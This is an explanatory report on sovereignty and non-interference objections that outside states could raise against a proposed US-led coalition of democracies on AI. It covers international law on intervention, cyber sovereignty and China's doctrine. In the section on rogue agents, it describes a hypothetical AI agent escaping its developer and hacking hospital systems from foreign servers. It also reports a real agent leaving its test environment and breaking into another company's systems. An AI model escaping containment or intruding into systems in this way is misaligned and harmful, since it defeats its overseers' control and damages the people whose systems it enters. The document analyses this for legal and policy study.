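# Sovereignty and non-interference objections to AI coalitions from the states left outside them

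## What is an AI entente, and which states would be outside it?

An AI entente is a group of mainly democratic states that pools its resources for artificial intelligence, denies them to rivals and acts jointly on the technology's dangers. In diplomacy, an entente is an understanding between governments that stops short of a full alliance. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, applied the word to AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He proposed that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in AI and use its lead to shape a more peaceful and democratic world.

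The idea reached heads of government in June 2026, when, at a closed-door lunch of the G7, the club of large rich democracies, Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada was in favour but no binding outcome followed. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) also lists the head of OpenAI as a supporter. Two smaller efforts to build blocs already exist: Pax Silica, a US-led group for AI, chip and mineral supply chains, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated.

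Most of the world's governments would start outside such a coalition. An outside state is any state that is not a member, whether it is a rival, takes neither side or was never invited. The coalition's actions would still affect these states. Such an action is a stabilization measure if it is meant to prevent a catastrophe or conflict caused by AI.

### The strategy in its own texts

Proposals for a league of technological democracies predate the use of "entente" for an AI coalition. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the United States work through its network of allies to promote a democratic way of using AI. The Atlantic Council's *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022) argued that powerful democracies need their own institutions because autocracies obstruct inclusive bodies such as the United Nations, and later writers kept this argument.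 Amodei added a theory of how a lead in AI could reorder world politics.

The theory depends on what Amodei calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. In the 2024 version, the coalition first secures its supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. Even a temporary advantage might be enough. The coalition then uses AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition offers to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries join, the worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they are better off giving up competition with the democracies, because they then receive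 the same benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei calls the best case an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up.

The plan also concerns other countries' internal affairs. One of its stated purposes is to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian states. Amodei hopes that democracies with better AI can win an "information war" by offering information and AI services that autocracies lack the skill to block. Dissidents might carry an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

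Amodei took the term from a paper that the research organisation RAND was then preparing. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark reported that other people in the same circles privately used blunter names, "hegemony" and "crush China". He argued that the strategy was against America's own security interests.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* expanded the sketch into a programme of six tasks. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another. They would align their safety rules for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and their police and intelligence services would track misuse together. They would spread AI's economic benefits, including to developing countries. They would use AI to defend each other and protect each other from adversaries' AI. Each member would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Members would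 also help each other through employment shocks.

The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit countries "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Ideally the whole world would join. Amodei also wants to make it "less and less attractive to be outside". It is unclear which countries would be denied chips. In one sentence, the coalition would deny the supply chain to "those outside it", while in a later one, members would deny chips to "adversaries". Both descriptions cover China, but a country that is neither a member nor an adversary could buy the hardware only under the second.

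In the same essay, Amodei makes a promise about sovereignty, which is a state's supreme authority over its own territory and its legal equality with other states. He writes that governments would coordinate their policies but each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs". In context, this reads as a promise to members. It is consistent with the conditions members accept on how they govern, because a state that freely agrees to conditions is using its sovereignty. A state that declines to join receives no equivalent assurance, and Amodei expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression.

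Amodei's views on speed have since shifted. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Amodei still worries about authoritarian powers, and one drawback Amodei sees in simply not building the technology is that they would end up with it.

### The case for a coalition

The strategy responds to a fear of what autocrats could do with powerful AI. Today they need soldiers, police and censors to carry out their orders, and some of those people will refuse to go past a certain point. In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI would remove that check. A government could follow every citizen with armed drones, read all electronic communication for signs of disloyalty, and tailor propaganda to each person over years. It could also use the same tools against its neighbours.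 Amodei later estimated that a country three years behind in AI might be as helpless as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

Nuclear weapons might not deter an attacker whose AI can find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never create a clear moment for a nuclear response. Defensive technology would help only a country with comparably powerful AI. Amodei adds that each generation of AI helps to build the next, so an early leader may pull further ahead. Even a stable balance between blocs would leave people in the autocratic ones with little hope of removing their rulers. On these premises, someone will hold a dominant position, and the best available candidates are governments that courts, voters and legislatures can restrain. Amodei still ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the dangers,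 just after the Chinese Communist Party, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could bypass the usual safeguards.

Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny make a more cautious case for a coalition in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024). Zelikow is a historian and former diplomat, Cuéllar a former judge, Schmidt a former head of Google, and Matheny was then running RAND. They take no position on whether human-level AI is near. They start from two threats: hostile governments or groups using the most advanced models, and a highly capable model escaping control. They then ask who could prepare for these threats in time.

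Zelikow and colleagues base their answer on the history of arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and did so only after the worst confrontation had passed. Zelikow and colleagues find the record of the biological and chemical weapons conventions discouraging, and that of the nuclear non-proliferation regime mixed. A small group, by contrast, could build on an existing advantage, because suppliers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate AI hardware outside China. The paper's best reason for keeping the group small is probably a practical one. To learn what an enemy's AI could do, the defenders may have to build and test models designed to cause terrible harm, and few people would want 190 governments to have access to that work.

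The resulting design has three circles. The innermost does the secret defensive work and grows out of the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. A wider circle of AI producers and suppliers agrees on safeguards, and China would be welcome to join it if it set up its own institute. The widest circle shares scientific findings with everyone. Zelikow and colleagues also discuss a bargain, possibly enforced through export controls, in which producing countries share the benefits of safe AI with states that accept limits on their own AI activities. They think it worth considering but do not endorse it, and they warn against formalising a divide between "haves" and "have nots" so early.

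Finally, Anthropic argues in a post with two scenarios for 2028 that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed if America first defends its lead in computing power. On this view, the coalition is a step towards a wider agreement.

These arguments do not all support the same coalition. The slowness of universal treaties is a good reason for a few capable states to start early on testing and defence, but a much weaker reason to make life worse for states that stay out. That part of the strategy also depends on the claim that a lead in AI turns into dominance, for which the evidence is thin. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why energy, manufacturing and alliances would suddenly count for so little. Bauschard also asks why we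 should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became strong enough to outweigh all of those. These questions weaken Amodei's version more than the Hoover paper's, which requires only that a nasty surprise be possible.

### What the coalition would do

Six kinds of stabilization measure come out of these proposals, some of them explicit and some implied:

- Chip denial uses export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods abroad, to keep AI chips and chipmaking machines from rivals.
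- Monitoring of computing power tells the coalition who is running large amounts of AI hardware, and for what.
- Defence against rogue AI agents across borders means finding and stopping AI systems that have escaped control, wherever they run.
- Restricted access keeps the most powerful models from users or countries that the coalition does not trust.
- Conditional benefits are AI services, medicines or investment for states that accept the coalition's terms.
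- Military superiority means AI-equipped forces that no rival can match.

They are at very different stages. The United States has practised chip denial against China since October 2022, through rules that The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls "sweeping, unilateral, extraterritorial". "Extraterritorial" means that the rules also bind companies in other countries. Chips with built-in limits on misuse could help with monitoring, but work on them was at a very early stage when Zelikow and colleagues wrote. Defence against rogue agents raises the hardest territorial problem, because an escaped system might be running on a server in a country that has not joined. Amodei's list of tasks does not cover that case.

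Governments that object to such measures rely on a few terms that are easy to confuse. Non-intervention is the legal rule that a state may not coerce another on matters the other may decide freely. Lawyers call those matters the reserved domain, and the standard example is a country's choice of political system. Non-interference is a broader political doctrine that states should keep out of each other's internal affairs, even when no coercion is involved. A government can therefore complain of interference where a court would find no unlawful intervention. Digital sovereignty is the claim that a state may govern the networks, data and AI on its territory as it chooses.

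### Three kinds of outside state

China and Russia are the coalition's rivals. Amodei ranks China second only to the United States in AI and considers it the country most likely to overtake it. Russia is far weaker in AI but has a large nuclear arsenal and is at war with a country that the democracies support. The coalition is meant to threaten both governments. Amodei favours helping democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also sets out a stronger argument, that autocracy is no longer acceptable once powerful AI exists. A ruling party that reads this will see a challenge to its survival that better terms of trade will not remove. Rank matters too, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

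A non-aligned state with options is in a different position, because both sides want something from it. Vietnam, for example, plans to use its existing factories to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from one to eight per cent in ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026). The Bennett School also notes that countries are building many partnerships at once. Political scientists call this hedging, which means keeping ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. A state that hedges may not object to the coalition's safety aims, but it loses when membership, or access to chips, requires it to choose a side.

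Such a state could hardly go it alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* estimates private American investment in AI at nearly $286 billion in 2025, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to spending that much. Hosting other people's hardware is also complicated if the state is not a democracy. Amodei puts non-democratic countries with large data centres third on his list of dangers, because their governments could seize the machines and the AI running on them. The coalition might therefore seek such a country as a partner while also treating it as a risk.

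The remaining states have neither significant AI capacity nor a seat in the bodies that write the rules. Many belong to the Global South, a loose name for the mostly once-colonised or still developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The Global South, which also includes Vietnam, has no common policy. Chip denial does little direct harm to the poorest of the remaining states, since they were not going to buy many frontier chips. They are more likely to worry about dependence. They would live with the results of an AI catastrophe they could do nothing to prevent, and would receive benefits on terms they had no part in setting.

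In the 2024 essay, Amodei contrasts income per head of about $2,000 in Sub-Saharan Africa with $75,000 in the United States, and says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI helped only the rich world. The essay offers a dream scenario in which developing countries grow by 20 per cent a year, with half of that growth coming from economic decisions made with AI. Amodei raises the question of how to get governments to adopt AI's economic advice while respecting self-determination, and calls it important, but does not answer it.

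These differences affect how each state is likely to respond to the coalition. A poor state may fail to follow the coalition's rules simply because it lacks inspectors or money. A rival has far more means for backlash, which is resistance provoked by the coalition's own measures. A vote on the rules and a guaranteed share of the benefits could largely satisfy a government that objects to having no say. Vietnam would more likely ask for permission to keep trading with both sides, and China for an end to containment. The coalition could not end containment without giving up much of its original purpose.

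## What may one state lawfully do inside another?

Governments that resist outside pressure often appeal to "Westphalian" sovereignty, the idea that each state has exclusive authority within its own borders and that other states must stay out. The name comes from the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. The usual account, that Europe's rulers agreed to this principle in those treaties, is mostly wrong, but the law that binds states today does not depend on it.

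### What happened in 1648

The treaties of Münster and Osnabrück were largely a constitutional and religious settlement for the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of German lands under an emperor, though they also gave territory to France and Sweden. The empire's princes kept the right to make alliances not aimed at the emperor or the empire. The treaties contain no general principle of sovereignty and no rule against intervention. They even took away much of the princes' freedom to impose their own religion on their subjects, and they made France and Sweden guarantors of the settlement, which gave both countries legal grounds for intervening in German affairs.

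In *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2003), Andreas Osiander argued that scholars of international relations measure the present against a "largely imaginary" past. According to Schmidt (2011), in *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, earlier writers treated the Peace of Westphalia as a historical event and drew lessons from it, including about the beginnings of collective security. The phrase "Westphalian system" came to mean a fixed combination of state supremacy, territory and non-intervention only from the late 1960s.

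Krasner (2001) argues in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* that rulers never kept to the model. They used it as a reference point and departed from it when they had the power and a reason. Krasner sorts these departures into conventions, contracts, coercion and imposition. A state that signs a human rights treaty or accepts a lender's conditions gives up some autonomy by choice. Under coercion, a stronger state threatens a weaker one, and under imposition it dictates terms the weaker state cannot refuse. An AI coalition could do all of this. A member that promises not to use AI for repression has made a contract, while cutting off a state's chip supply until it changes its conduct is much closer to coercion.

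Frequent breaches do not abolish a legal rule. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, addressed this in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) summarises the judgment as saying that a rule stands when a state breaks it but denies the act, and weakens when states openly claim a right to do what it forbids. Given the breaches, an outside state cannot truthfully claim that sovereignty has been respected for four centuries. But a supporter of the coalition cannot dismiss non-intervention as a relic of 1648, because the rule still stands and its binding version is mostly a product of the twentieth century.

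### The Charter and the 1970 declaration

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter of 1945 bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. Article 2(4) forbids them to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 2(7), which governments often quote against each other, restricts only the UN. It bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but leaves the Security Council free to take enforcement action.

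Non-intervention between states is a rule of customary international law, which consists of general practices that states accept as law. Britain said in 1966 that the UN Charter does not set out the rule, but that it follows from the ban on force and the equality of states. Braverman (2022) repeated that view as Britain's Attorney General in the speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*.

The UN General Assembly stated the rule more fully in the Friendly Relations Declaration, which it adopted by consensus in 1970. Under the declaration, no state or group of states may intervene, directly or indirectly, in another state's internal or external affairs for any reason whatever. States may not use economic or political measures to coerce another state into subordinating its sovereign rights, or support subversion aimed at violently overthrowing its government. The declaration is not a treaty,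 but the ICJ has relied on it as evidence of customary international law. Because the rule covers groups of states, a coalition gets no extra rights by acting together. Preventing an AI catastrophe, however good a reason, does not by itself excuse an intervention.

### The Nicaragua test

In the early 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It also laid mines near Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the ICJ ruled mostly in its favour. Under the court's test, an unlawful intervention must use coercion and bear on the reserved domain, which for the court includes a state's political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy.

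An act is prohibited intervention only if it coerces a state on a matter within its reserved domain. A foreign minister who denounces another country's elections is commenting on its reserved domain but coercing nobody. A government that threatens sanctions unless another stops torturing prisoners is applying pressure, but torture is outside the reserved domain because no state is legally free to torture.

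Support for the contras was plainly an unlawful intervention. The United States had also ended aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and then banned all trade with it. The court did not regard these economic measures as a breach of the customary rule on non-intervention, although it found that the trade ban broke a commercial treaty between the two countries.

This part of the judgment is the main reason export controls are usually lawful. Custom does not oblige a state to sell its goods to another. Braverman classed economic sanctions and exclusion from international groupings as retorsion, which means acts that are unfriendly but lawful in themselves. On this view, Britain and its allies could use them whether or not the other side had broken the law. An American refusal to sell AI chips to China easily fits this category. Treaties can still prohibit such measures, as the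 commercial treaty did in the 1986 case, and rules that bind companies in third countries raise a separate question about how far one state's jurisdiction extends.

Conditions are harder to defend than plain refusals. Amodei's offer of AI benefits in return for help in promoting democracy touches the political system, the first item on the court's list. That meets the first part of the test, and the remaining question is whether withholding a benefit amounts to coercion. In the Nicaragua case it did not. The African Union (2024), in its common position on international law in cyberspace, defines coercion more widely, as a policy "designed to impose restraints on the will of a foreign State". The policy may use economic means, and it need not succeed or remove all choice. If a coalition controlled nearly all the AI services that a country's hospitals relied on, and demanded constitutional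 changes in return, that country would have a decent argument under the African Union's definition but would probably lose under Nicaragua. Willmer (2023), in *Does Digitalization Reshape the Principle of Non-Intervention?*, finds the principle still vague and notes that scholars who try to fill the gaps reach starkly different results.

Covert disruption is legally much riskier. Braverman said that cyber operations that stop hospital computers, cut the power supply, interfere with monetary policy or disrupt an election count would be unlawful if they were coercive. She also argued that an operation can be coercive without forcing any specific decision, if it deprives a government of control over something it is entitled to control. Her speech was a warning to states such as Russia and China, but the same definition would apply to a coalition.

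Suppose a coalition member secretly sabotages a rival's national AI programme for months to keep its own lead. The programme is part of the rival's economic and defence policy, and the rival's government has lost control of it. On Braverman's account, this looks like unlawful intervention. Kurosaki reads the British rule more narrowly and thinks secretly corrupting an AI model's training data would not count, because the target government could still choose its policies freely. That may be right about one poisoned dataset, but it is less convincing about a long campaign designed to make the policy fail.

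The "information war" that Amodei hopes democracies will win falls somewhere between clearly lawful and clearly unlawful conduct. Braverman considers gathering information and exerting influence routine in international relations. The African Union lists "instruments of information" among the possible means of intervention, but only counts their use as intervention if it is coercive. Uncensored news would probably pass both tests. Funding and training an armed opposition would come close to repeating the facts of the 1986 Nicaragua case.

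### Is sovereignty in cyberspace a rule of its own?

Much of what states do in each other's networks is not coercive. An intelligence service that quietly copies files, for example, does not force the victim to do anything. Whether it breaks the law depends on whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a state can break or only a principle underlying narrower rules such as non-intervention.

Britain takes the second view and has held it publicly since 2018. Braverman argued that a prohibition must be clearly established before it binds anyone, and that the general concept of sovereignty is too unclear to yield a specific ban on cyber operations beyond non-intervention. She also wanted to protect the ordinary, legitimate activity that crosses borders online millions of times a second. Kurosaki points to another British interest in rejecting a separate rule, which would expose the quiet intrusions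 of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to legal challenge. The United States has been vaguer. In a 2021 statement, it accepted that a cyber operation may break international law "in certain circumstances" but did not commit itself to sovereignty as a rule.

The African Union takes the opposite view. Its Peace and Security Council adopted the common position in January 2024, and the African Union reports that its Assembly later endorsed it. Under this position, any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, however little harm it does. A state also may not enforce the law on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity from there, even if the enforcement is harmless. The African Union argues that, because of the gap in technical ability between states, only the most powerful could in practice use a right to enter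 other countries' networks, and they could abuse it.

Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) defends the pure sovereignty position. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) explains that, under this position, targeting data on a server in another state violates that state's sovereignty even if it causes no damage.

Most Western governments take a position between these two. They largely follow the Tallinn Manual, a guide that legal experts wrote at a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. Under the manual, sovereignty is a rule, but a cyber operation breaks it only if the operation causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions.

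A survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu of the same centre found that, by early 2026, 27 of NATO's 32 members had a position on how international law applies to cyber operations, either their own or through the European Union. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that most of these allies treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can break. They would probably see a breach where an operation does substantial harm, but not where its effects are negligible. So Britain is in a minority even among its allies, and those allies do not accept the African Union's position either. The Council of Europe counts only 35 states and two international organisations that have issued their own statements of any kind.

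Kurosaki argues that customary law is moving towards the African Union's position, and that AI will speed this up. The argument starts with the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief can copy them without breaking anything or changing any government's policy, so neither the Tallinn approach nor the British one clearly covers the theft, but a rule against unauthorised access would.

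Britain and the United States now describe AI infrastructure as a strategic asset, and the 24 signatories of the Pax Silica declaration have promised to protect sensitive technology from "undue access". These states want protection for their own data centres, but some of them do not accept that they owe the same protection to anyone else's.

This is persuasive as an account of incentives. China, whose claims to digital sovereignty also start from territory, has a similar interest in the rule. But a rule becomes customary law only if states follow it consistently, especially the states whose interests it affects most, and the states with the best cyber forces keep entering foreign networks. Kurosaki replies that states accused of such intrusions usually deny them, which leaves the rule intact. This argument works for a rule that already exists but is weaker for one that is still forming, because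 a denial may show only that the state does not want to be caught.

### The duty to prevent harm

Sovereignty also brings duties. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it found Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The court held that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

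Britain lost the other, less well-known half of the case. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and removed mines as evidence. Britain defended this as self-help. The court took Albania's failures into account but still found that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. It warned that a right to intervene in this way would be "reserved for the most powerful States". The African Union now quotes this line against foreign policing of networks.

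Lawyers call the duty to prevent such harm due diligence. The African Union accepts this duty in cyberspace, with limits that favour poor countries. A state must take whatever measures are feasible with the means it has, but it does not have to succeed. The duty begins only when the state knows or ought to know about the wrongful activity. Its control over the territory does not prove that it knew, and what it ought to know depends partly on its money and technical ability. If a coalition detects a threat and tells the host government, that government can no longer plead ignorance.

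Most NATO allies also regard due diligence as binding. ComplexDiscovery reports that Britain and the United States think it is not yet binding in cyberspace. Their approach gives a coalition more freedom to enter foreign networks but less legal basis for demanding that the host state deal with the problem.

The Corfu rule may not cover an AI system that acts on nobody's behalf, since only states commit internationally wrongful acts. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes relying instead on the duty to protect life under human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights has applied that duty to a natural disaster, and the UN's Human Rights Committee has applied it to disease and environmental damage, so the threat need not come from a human being. The paper extends the duty to a rogue AI, including one that threatens people across a border. This extension seems fair, but it would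 only oblige the host state to act, not permit another state to act in its place.

### "Unwilling or unable"

Some governments claim a right to act inside another state when the danger is great enough. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The "unwilling or unable" doctrine applies this to attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. It holds that if a group attacks from the territory of a state that will not or cannot stop it, the victim may use force there without the host state's consent.

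John Bellinger, a legal adviser to the US State Department, defended the doctrine in 2006 by asking what choices a threatened country has if the host state will not act against people who are planning to kill civilians. Critics reply that the UN's members agreed to an exception to the ban on force for attacks by states, and that the doctrine lets the state using force decide whether the host has done enough.

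Two surveys show how governments divide. *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?* (Chachko and Deeks, 2016) reviews official statements and uses of force since 1945. *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (Just Security, 2021) sorts what governments said at an informal Security Council meeting that Mexico convened in February 2021. It covers the slightly broader question of whether a state may use force against non-state groups at all without the host state's consent.

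| Position | Chachko and Deeks, 2016 | Just Security, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the doctrine or a broad right | Explicitly, 10: Australia, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Netherlands, Russia, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States. Implicitly, 3: Belgium, Iran, South Africa | 9: Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Netherlands, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States |
| Intermediate | No such category | 1: Austria |
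| Ambiguous | 10 entries, among them France, India and a group of Arab states | 7: France, India, Norway, Pakistan, Qatar, Russia, St Vincent and the Grenadines |
| Rejects it | 6: Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico, Syria, Venezuela | 4: Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka |

Together, the lists contain 16 states that have at some point supported the doctrine or something close to it, and eight that have rejected it. The UN has 193 members. Sixteen is a generous count, because Chachko and Deeks counted a state as a supporter if it had invoked the test even once. Russia is on their list, but in 2021 it told the meeting that if a government is fighting terrorists and is open to cooperation, other states must ask for its consent.

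The African Union's common position accepts self-defence only against an armed attack attributable to a state. If it is counted as the view of all 55 members, the opponents then far outnumber the supporters. It should probably count for somewhat less than 55 separate statements, because it comes from a collective paper about cyberspace and some members have themselves sent forces after armed groups abroad. It also puts South Africa on both sides.

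The remaining states have said nothing about the doctrine. Mexico (2025), in a position paper for the UN, argues that nobody should read their silence as consent. Governments outside the Security Council often do not learn that another state has reported an act of self-defence, and the Council left ten such reports undiscussed in 2020 and seven in 2021. Mexico has tried since 2022 to get the subject onto the agenda of a UN committee that works by consensus, but a minority of states, all of which have invoked the doctrine, have blocked it. Brunnée and Toope (2017), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, had already concluded that the doctrine lacked the consistent and widespread support that a new customary rule needs.

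Recent practice has probably hurt the reputation of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. In September 2025 President Trump cited the "inability or unwillingness" of states in the region to justify a strike on an alleged drug-smuggling boat in the Caribbean, as Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025) recounts. A week later Israel struck Hamas officials in Qatar, which was mediating in the war. Even someone who had advocated the doctrine for more than twenty years doubted, in Just Security's *Striking Hamas in Qatar*, that the operation had stayed within its limits. The doctrine's legal status was still in dispute in July 2026, when Opinio Juris published *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*.

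### A rogue agent on foreign servers

Suppose an AI agent escapes from its developer in a coalition country and installs itself in a commercial data centre in an outside state. From there it breaks into hospital systems in several coalition countries. A coalition government's defensive AI then enters the data centre's servers without asking anyone and disables the agent. Smaller escapes have already happened. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its agents had left a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (TechRadar, *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, 2026).

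If officials send an AI system into foreign servers, their state is responsible for what the system does there, as it would be for the actions of a human team. An essay in Just Security on AI agents points out that states may not use such agents to undermine another state's sovereignty or to interfere coercively in its affairs.

The operation probably passes the Nicaragua test because the coalition wants to stop the agent, not change the host's policies. The answer could be different if the host had decided to keep the agent running, perhaps to study it, because the coalition would then be overriding a government's decision about its own territory. It could also be different if the shutdown took the host's hospitals offline.

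Whether the operation violates sovereignty depends on whose view of the law one applies. Britain does not recognise sovereignty as a separate rule that can be broken, so in its view an operation that does not coerce is lawful. In the African Union's view, the operation was unlawful from the moment of entry. Under the Tallinn approach, the answer depends on what the operation did. Crashing the data centre would be a breach, but deleting only one program might not be, although the host could object that stopping crime on its territory is police work and therefore a governmental function. Japan has already authorised "remote access and neutralization measures" as part of its cyber defence, and Kurosaki notes that it relies on the latitude of the Tallinn approach.

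The ban on force is a lesser obstacle, because switching off a program is hardly comparable to a conventional attack. The African Union would consider applying the ban if an operation caused physical damage or permanently disabled critical infrastructure, and many Western governments would take a similar view. A careful shutdown would fall well below that threshold.

If the operation did violate the host's sovereignty, the coalition would need an excuse. The law of countermeasures might provide one. It lets the victim of an unlawful act take otherwise unlawful steps to make the wrongdoer stop, so it applies only if the host has already committed a wrong. A capable government that knew about the agent and did nothing may have committed one, but not a government that nobody warned or a poor one that tried its best and failed. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, by contrast, the poor state's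 inability is what would expose it to force. The coalition could warn the host and wait for an answer, but by then the agent may have copied itself elsewhere.

A state may plead necessity even if the host is not at fault. Breaking an obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. For a truly dangerous agent, this looks like the coalition's best legal argument. But a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, and in this example the agent came from a company in a coalition country. Whether a government contributes to an escape by regulating its AI companies badly is an open question. The African Union has reserved its position on both countermeasures and necessity.

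The coalition would have to invoke self-defence only if it needed to use force, for instance by destroying the data centre. The agent's own conduct would first have to amount to an armed attack. Most governments reserve that term for the gravest uses of force, while the United States applies it to any unlawful use of force. Deaths in the hospitals might be enough. The African Union would still reject the claim, because no state was behind the attack. The governments that accept self-defence against non-state groups developed that view for organisations such as Islamic State, which have members, leaders and a cause. They have not settled whether a program acting on nobody's orders can commit an armed attack.

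Consent would remove nearly all of these difficulties. A host state could agree in advance to joint shutdowns, or its national cyber response team could give permission by phone. The African Union's paper encourages cooperation through such teams. The Security Council could also authorise action, if neither China nor Russia vetoed it. A coalition that wants to act within minutes in a country that has not consented would have to rely on Britain's view of sovereignty, which most of Britain's allies reject.

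## What does China mean by non-interference?

Chinese officials use "non-interference" to mean that other governments should keep out of China's political system, its territorial questions (above all Taiwan) and its choice of how to develop. They object to interference in these matters even when it involves no coercion. The principle is older than Communist China, but Beijing's standard statement of it comes from a 1954 agreement with India about Tibet. Officials have since extended it to the internet, military alliances and, from 2023, AI, and it now covers most of what an AI coalition would do. Beijing probably cares much more about some parts of it than others.

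### Tibet, Taiwan and Party rule

The governments of China and India (1954) set out the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence at the start of an agreement on trade and pilgrimage, signed in Beijing. They promised respect for each other's territorial integrity and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence.

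The agreement mattered most for Tibet. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China's Initiation of the Five Principles of Peaceful Co-Existence*, Britain had gained special privileges there through treaties forced on China's last dynasty, and independent India hoped to keep them. China, whose troops had entered Tibet in 1950, insisted that India give them up. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, proposed the Five Principles on the first day of the talks. India accepted them, along with a treaty that called the territory the "Tibet Region of China". Non-interference thus ended India's privileges in Tibet and also closed Tibet's status to outside discussion. Arpi (2004), a historian of Tibet, notes that nobody even told the Tibetans about the negotiations.

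The principles reached a larger audience when 29 governments met at the Asian-African Conference (1955) in Bandung, Indonesia. Several delegates called communism a new form of colonialism and accused communists of subverting other countries. In *Supplementary Speech of Premier Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session*, Zhou (1955) reminded them that nearly all their peoples had suffered under colonial rule. He called Taiwan an internal affair and argued that the Chinese people had chosen a state led by the Communist Party and that their revolution had not come from abroad. He added that a country that opposed outside interference could hardly want to interfere in others. To reassure China's neighbours, he offered to settle the dual nationality of more than ten million overseas Chinese, whom some governments suspected of disloyalty.

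Beijing urgently needed these arguments. The defeated Nationalists on Taiwan still held China's seat at the UN, and the United States supported them. By treating Taiwan as an internal affair, Beijing could call American support interference. It could also claim that the people had chosen the Party, so foreign criticism of one-party rule was an attack on their choice. The memory of colonialism gave Zhou common ground with governments that feared communism.

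The conference adopted ten principles of its own, beginning with respect for fundamental human rights, which the Five Principles do not mention. The press report *Bandung Proposals Cover Wide Range* records that the delegates promised not to put pressure on other countries and to avoid collective defence arrangements that served the big powers. They also accepted each state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, under the UN Charter. These principles would allow a coalition that protected its members from AI attacks, but not one that existed to keep one great power ahead.

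### From the internet to alliances

Cyber sovereignty extended the doctrine of non-interference to information. Xi (2015), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, told an internet conference in Wuzhen that sovereign equality also applies in cyberspace, and that each country may choose its own path of cyber development, internet regulation and online policies. *Every country should govern its own Internet* (2015) reported that China was then blocking Facebook, Twitter and some Western websites. Foreign interference, which in 1954 meant something like a foreign power's privileges in Tibet, could under cyber sovereignty also mean helping people to read what their government has blocked.

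*China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, which China submitted to the UN, defines sovereignty in cyberspace as "internal supremacy and external independence". McCarthy, a journalist at the South China Morning Post, reported that 27 nations followed an earlier Chinese submission in 2019 with a call for a "free, open" cyberspace.

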